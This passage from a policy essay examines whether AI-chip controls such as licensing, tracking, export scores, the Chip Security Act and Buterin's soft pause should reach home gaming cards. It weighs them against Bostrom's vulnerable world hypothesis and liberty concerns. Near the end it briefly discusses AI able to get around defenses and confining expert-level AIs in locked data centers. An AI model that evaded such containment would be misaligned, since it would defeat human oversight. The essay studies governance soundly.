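Researchers have mostly designed these controls for data-center chips. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed operating licenses for AI chips in data centers. O’Gara and colleagues, who include a fellow at the research organization RAND, favor this narrow target because high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them would barely affect other computing. They also consider it easier and more desirable to oversee the handful of companies at the frontier than the many startups and academics who use AI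 hardware.

O'Gara and colleagues still treat gaming cards as relevant. Some customers have bought them in bulk and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. The researchers suggest that chip companies might themselves want monitoring, to keep cheap cards out of a market where they sell expensive ones.

Extending the controls to homes would create practical problems that don't arise in data centers. A gaming PC that stops responding may just be switched off, whereas a server that does so is suspicious. Companies can have staff renew licenses, but millions of players would need an automatic system that never failed when they wanted to play. Owners would also have years of physical access to the card, which would give them time to tamper with it. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical tampering as an unsolved problem even for AI chips, where inspectors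 can visit the buyers. The controls also wouldn't work on cards already sold unless their existing hardware could support them.

Nvidia has tried once before to restrict how people use its gaming cards. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards, it released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. Nvidia said the limiter relied on a secure check between the driver, the chip and the firmware, and it later added limiters to other models. Within weeks of the launch, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the restriction. By May 2022, independent programmers had restored full mining speed. That September, Ethereum stopped using GPUs for mining, which made the limiter unnecessary.

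A license check designed into the chip could be harder to defeat than the mining limiter. But the mining limiter only had to detect one kind of calculation. Games now upscale images using the same circuits as AI training, so a limiter that slowed training would have to distinguish between two similar uses. The episode also shows how many skilled people will try to remove a restriction when the product is popular and removing it is profitable.

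### When export rules reached a gaming card

US export controls are the only government limits on AI chips that have covered a gaming card. The Commerce Department scores each chip by its total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 990 × 16, or 15,840.

The first version of the rules, from October 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and had very fast links to other chips, which gaming cards lack. In October 2023 the department dropped the second condition, after Nvidia had made versions of its AI chips for China with slower links. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, does about 330 trillion operations per second in its faster 16-bit mode. That gives it a score of about 5,285, so the change put it under the same rules as the H100.

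The rules made some allowance for consumer products. Gaming cards that scored below 4,800 were exempt, though some data-center chips below that score needed a license. Sellers of faster gaming cards could notify the department of a shipment to China instead of applying for a full license. Nvidia chose to make a slightly slower card, the RTX 4090D, and did the same for the next generation.

| Chip | Approximate score |
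|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 |
| *Threshold* | *4,800* |
| RTX 5090D (for China) | 4,750 |
| RTX 4090D (for China) | 4,710 |

Both Chinese versions score just under the threshold. This would be a poor result for a pause, because the 4090D scores about a tenth lower than the 4090, and a buyer could make up the difference with a few more cards. A fixed threshold will also cover cheaper cards as gaming hardware improves, whether or not anyone uses them for AI.

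The score remained in use in late 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that a rule in force since November 19 requires a license for overseas data centers that supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. That equals about 760 H100s. Washington was also considering case-by-case sales to China of the H200, a successor to the H100.

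These rules apply to companies that export chips, move them between countries or supply computing to restricted customers. They place no duty on a person who buys an RTX 5090 in Ohio and keeps it there. The government can stop a shipment without knowing who owns cards inside the country, so the export rules offer little guidance on running a domestic registry.

### Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

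Nvidia publicly opposed built-in controls in August 2025, days after Chinese regulators summoned it over suspected security risks in one of its AI chips. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He argued that attackers would find any such weakness and that a single built-in control could fail for everyone at once. He accepted optional software that users control, such as phone-finding features.

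Nvidia's own tracking software at first fell within that exception. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their data-center chips and can indicate which country they are in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and judges location from server data and signal delays. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out Nvidia chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia gave no start date, and the requirement does not cover gamers.

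The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking for exported chips, but whether it covers gaming cards depends on the version. As first drafted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined covered products by their export-control numbers, and that definition had no exception for consumer hardware. The RTX 4090 and 5090 score high enough to fall under those controls, so the draft could have required tracking for exports of these gaming cards.

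A later version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), closes off that possibility. Offered to the House defense bill in June, it excludes chips "not designed or marketed for use in a data center" and all chips inside the United States. The Commerce Department could not use it to demand kill switches, features that limit where a chip works, or physical hardware changes for location checks. Exporters could comply through inspections, a trusted company's statement that it still has the chips, or timed location signals. The department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

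The range of options may let exporters choose a weak one. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, and that nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. The objection seems sound, although the department could write stricter rules than the bill requires.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They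 put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Still, Nvidia's decision later that month to require some customers to use tracking software makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for data-center chips.

By then the bill was close to passing as part of a larger one. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that senators planned to add it and two other chip bills to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on December 3 (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval lawmakers needed to attach them. The final text had not appeared by December 4, so it was unclear whether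 the exemption for gaming cards would survive.

Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. A system would verify the license before the chip could connect. If the bill defined "advanced" by the 2023 export score and had no exemption for consumer products, Americans would need a license to run an RTX 5090.

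## What monitoring personal hardware would cost in liberty, and the proposed alternatives

If a gaming PC could train a dangerous model, enforcement would have to go much further than licensing graphics cards. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what a society might have to do if ordinary people could cause mass destruction with ordinary materials.

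### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. No ball can be put back, because a technology can't be uninvented. He thinks humanity has so far avoided drawing a black ball through luck, not careful policy.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes." Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Secrecy would have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery. Governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, he expects that nihilists and extortionists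 would have destroyed many cities, and that governments would have responded with paid informants, police raids on homes and constant digital monitoring.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

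Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Police would have to stop all of them in advance, and any country that refused to try would endanger the rest. He concludes that only extremely effective policing combined with strong global governance would protect against most inventions of this kind.

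Today's AI chips are more like enriched uranium, because few factories can make them and a large training run needs thousands. A gaming PC that could train a dangerous model would be more like the glass and batteries. AI could be an even harder case, because someone who means no harm could train an uncontrollable model in the mistaken belief that it is safe.

Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would record continuously, and AI would pass anything suspicious to a "freedom officer," who could question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 percent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year.

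The tag is a thought experiment, and Bostrom does not recommend it. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and he "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He does say that the hypothesis is a reason to develop stronger policing and global governance, and to view both more favorably.

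In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson replied to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper. He doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and he warned against relying too much on governance. Both objections have merit, because Bostrom explains what would follow if mass destruction became easy but does not estimate how likely that is, and a government able to prevent every such crime would be very hard to remove if it turned bad.

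Bostrom's paper also describes narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. The equivalent for AI would be to let people rent computing power from monitored data centers but not own fast chips. This would end private ownership of powerful computers, though nobody would have to wear a tag.

### What monitoring would mean at home

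Monitoring home hardware would require authorities to search houses or make computers report their own activity. American law makes searches difficult. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to scan a house from outside with a thermal camera, which they had used to detect lamps for growing marijuana. Inspectors can look for unusual heat from warehouses, but they could not freely scan homes the same way.

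A computer that reported its own activity would spare its owner a search, but the monitoring would be continuous. The simplest system would count operations, which can't distinguish a week of AI training from a week of 3D rendering. To tell them apart, the system would have to examine what the computer was running. Many people keep private letters, medical records and political writing on the same computer, so a government could use that access for much more than AI safety.

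Critics of AI licensing also worry that it would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organization fast.ai, made this case in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which is about the licensing and surveillance of AI models, not gaming cards. He argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a printing press, so its developer can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If regulators insist on that guarantee, he warned, only large companies and governments will have full access to the best models, and they will gain power over everyone else. He argued that openness lets many more people study the technology and build defenses.

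The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a prominent accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he warned that big AI companies would use fear of the technology to win protection from competitors, and he opposed any regulatory barrier to open-source AI. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has a stake in the outcome. Still, a license that costs a large company almost nothing could stop a hobbyist or volunteer project.

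Both men assume that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. That assumption fails in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, because no number of well-meaning bomb owners can protect a city from one who wants to destroy it. Much of the disagreement about home hardware depends on whether the assumption holds for advanced AI.

### The right to compute

Some American legislators want to settle the matter in advance. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the first law of its kind, allows the government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." Those resources include hardware, software and algorithms, so the definition covers a graphics card.

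The Montana law binds only state and local governments and expressly leaves federal law alone. Congress could therefore require a license for an RTX 5090 even in Montana, as the bill that Representative Foster plans for 2027 might do. Protection against the state would also depend on the facts, because a government interest counts as compelling only if less restrictive means can't achieve it. A court would probably reject a state registry of gaming cards while monitoring data centers is enough, but might accept one if home computers became a serious danger.

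Other states have been slow to follow. New Hampshire's House passed a similar bill in March 2026 after a 15–0 committee vote. The Senate sent it for further study in May (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026), and it did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*). An Ohio House committee approved a bill on June 10 (FastDemocracy, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*), but the full House had not passed it by August. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* also lists bills in South Carolina and Virginia.

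Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group that supports these laws, give the example of a family who learn that their home server is too powerful to run without special approval. They see a precedent in SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated AI models above a compute threshold, although they concede the threshold was meant for the largest developers. This slippery-slope argument is stronger than most because Yudkowsky and MIRI propose lowering their limits as algorithms improve.

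### Are chips like controlled drugs?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people exaggerate the threat to liberty. His *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) defends *AI 2040*, a scenario he wrote some of, against several critics who called it an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon." The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to track AI chips and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

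Alexander compares Plan A to American rules on controlled substances such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register with the government and accept inspections, as chip factories, their customers and data centers would under the plan. The drug rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people never notice the system. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th.

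The comparison works well for factories and data centers, which are few, belong to companies that already keep records, and can be inspected without entering anyone's home. It works much less well for private owners. Drug rules also apply to individuals. Pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult, and possessing the drug without a prescription is a crime. Alexander himself blames the ban on cocaine for no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. Those harms come from policing private possession, which home monitoring would require and Plan A avoids.

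Alexander says nobody would need a license for a laptop or phone. He points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so cheaper devices don't contain one. But that price will fall. Old server parts become cheap once newer hardware overtakes them, and one reader had built a home computer from such parts. If H100s follow the same path, a rule that applies to all AI chips will start to cover some homes even if nobody lowers a threshold.

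### Restricting research

MIRI would try to keep the amount of hardware needed to train dangerous AI from falling. It warns that if training methods keep getting three times more efficient each year, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, so its draft agreement would have governments ban research into more efficient training. If the ban worked, a limit of 16 H100s would stay safe for much longer, and gaming PCs might never need monitoring.

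A ban on some AI research would directly affect thousands of researchers instead of millions of computer owners, but it would restrict what those researchers may study and publish. Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017. Under a ban, publishing a comparable advance could be a crime. Officials would also have to separate forbidden work from ordinary statistics and software engineering, which often use the same mathematics.

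Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best, and his thought experiment gives reason to doubt that a ban could contain ideas for long. He argues that if nuclear weapons had been easy to make and the government had closed physics departments to hide this, students would have guessed why, some would have talked, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves.

MIRI's supporters can answer that a delay is still worth having. The low-compute algorithm that Byrnes expects is the difficult case, because researchers could discover it while working with small models. A research ban would matter most in that case and would also be hardest to enforce.

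### Plan A and the world's phones

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to research and would make AI companies publish their algorithms, in the hope of preventing any one company from gaining a decisive lead. The United States and China would control hardware by moving AI chips into licensed data centers that each side could inspect. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the group behind the plan expects to find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips this way.

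Consumer devices would stay outside the system. Alexander reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together, and that no government could assemble that many in secret. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, possible responses under the plan would be capping it with tradable permits, redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI, or both. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

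A cap would raise prices, but governments could apply it to manufacturers without knowing who owns each card. Redesigning the chips would be harder because games and AI training use much of the same computation. Engineers might do better to limit the connections between cards.

Production is also only part of the problem. If training methods improve threefold a year, every eight months of progress has the same effect as doubling the number of existing devices. A model that takes 5 to 10 percent of the world's devices to train today would take 0.02 to 0.04 percent in five years. Plan A is meant to slow this trend by steering companies toward larger training runs instead of better methods, but publishing the algorithms would help anyone with a hidden cluster.

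Alexander acknowledges that once university-scale hardware can train a dangerous AI, the two countries can no longer verify a deal, and that stopping the trend entirely might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions." Plan A would instead try to make advanced AI safe before that happens, so it would avoid monitoring home hardware only as long as that work stays on schedule.

The plan would still restrict people's freedom somewhat. After 2030, companies could not train new open-weight models, although nobody would search computers for old ones. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the scenario, objects that governments could read almost everything people do with AI, because nearly all of it would run in monitored data centers. The plan would reserve only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services guaranteed to keep no record of what users write, a millionth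 of the 100 billion it would allow without that guarantee.

One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with far more private computing. This concession matters to owners of gaming PCs, who can run open-weight models at home without a company or government seeing the text. That freedom would be worth less each year if nobody could release new models.

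### A pause for industrial chips

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more limited measure, a "soft pause," in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. At a critical moment, governments would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Buterin would first try making developers and users liable for the harm their AI causes, and would support the pause only if convinced that liability was not enough.

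Each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that shut it down unless it received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work on every chip, so the three bodies could only authorize all chips or none, and a government could not quietly keep its own data centers running while everyone else's stopped. Chips made before the scheme began would lack the component, so manufacturers would have to start installing it well before anyone needed a pause.

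Buterin deliberately left out consumer hardware. A pause that aims to remove 90 to 99 percent of computing power can ignore laptops, and he wanted to avoid putting spy chips or kill switches in them. He also expected people to resist extending the scheme to consumers because getting a signature every week would be a nuisance. That safeguard looks weak, since most gaming PCs are online every day. The pause's short duration is better protection. If methods improve threefold each year, they would make up for a tenfold cut in computing power in about two years and a hundredfold cut in about four.

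Buterin would use the time to build defenses, such as more secure software and better protection against pandemics. In Bostrom's framework, a period of vulnerability ends once people can afford adequate protection, so such defenses could remove the need for surveillance. If DNA suppliers refused dangerous orders, for instance, they could stop someone from making a virus that an AI had designed on a home computer.

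Defenses of this kind are less useful against an AI that can find ways around them. To address that danger, Plan A would confine AIs about as capable as the best human experts to locked data centers and use them for roughly ten years to work out how to make stronger systems safe. If this worked, defenders would have trustworthy AI far more powerful than anything a person could train at home.
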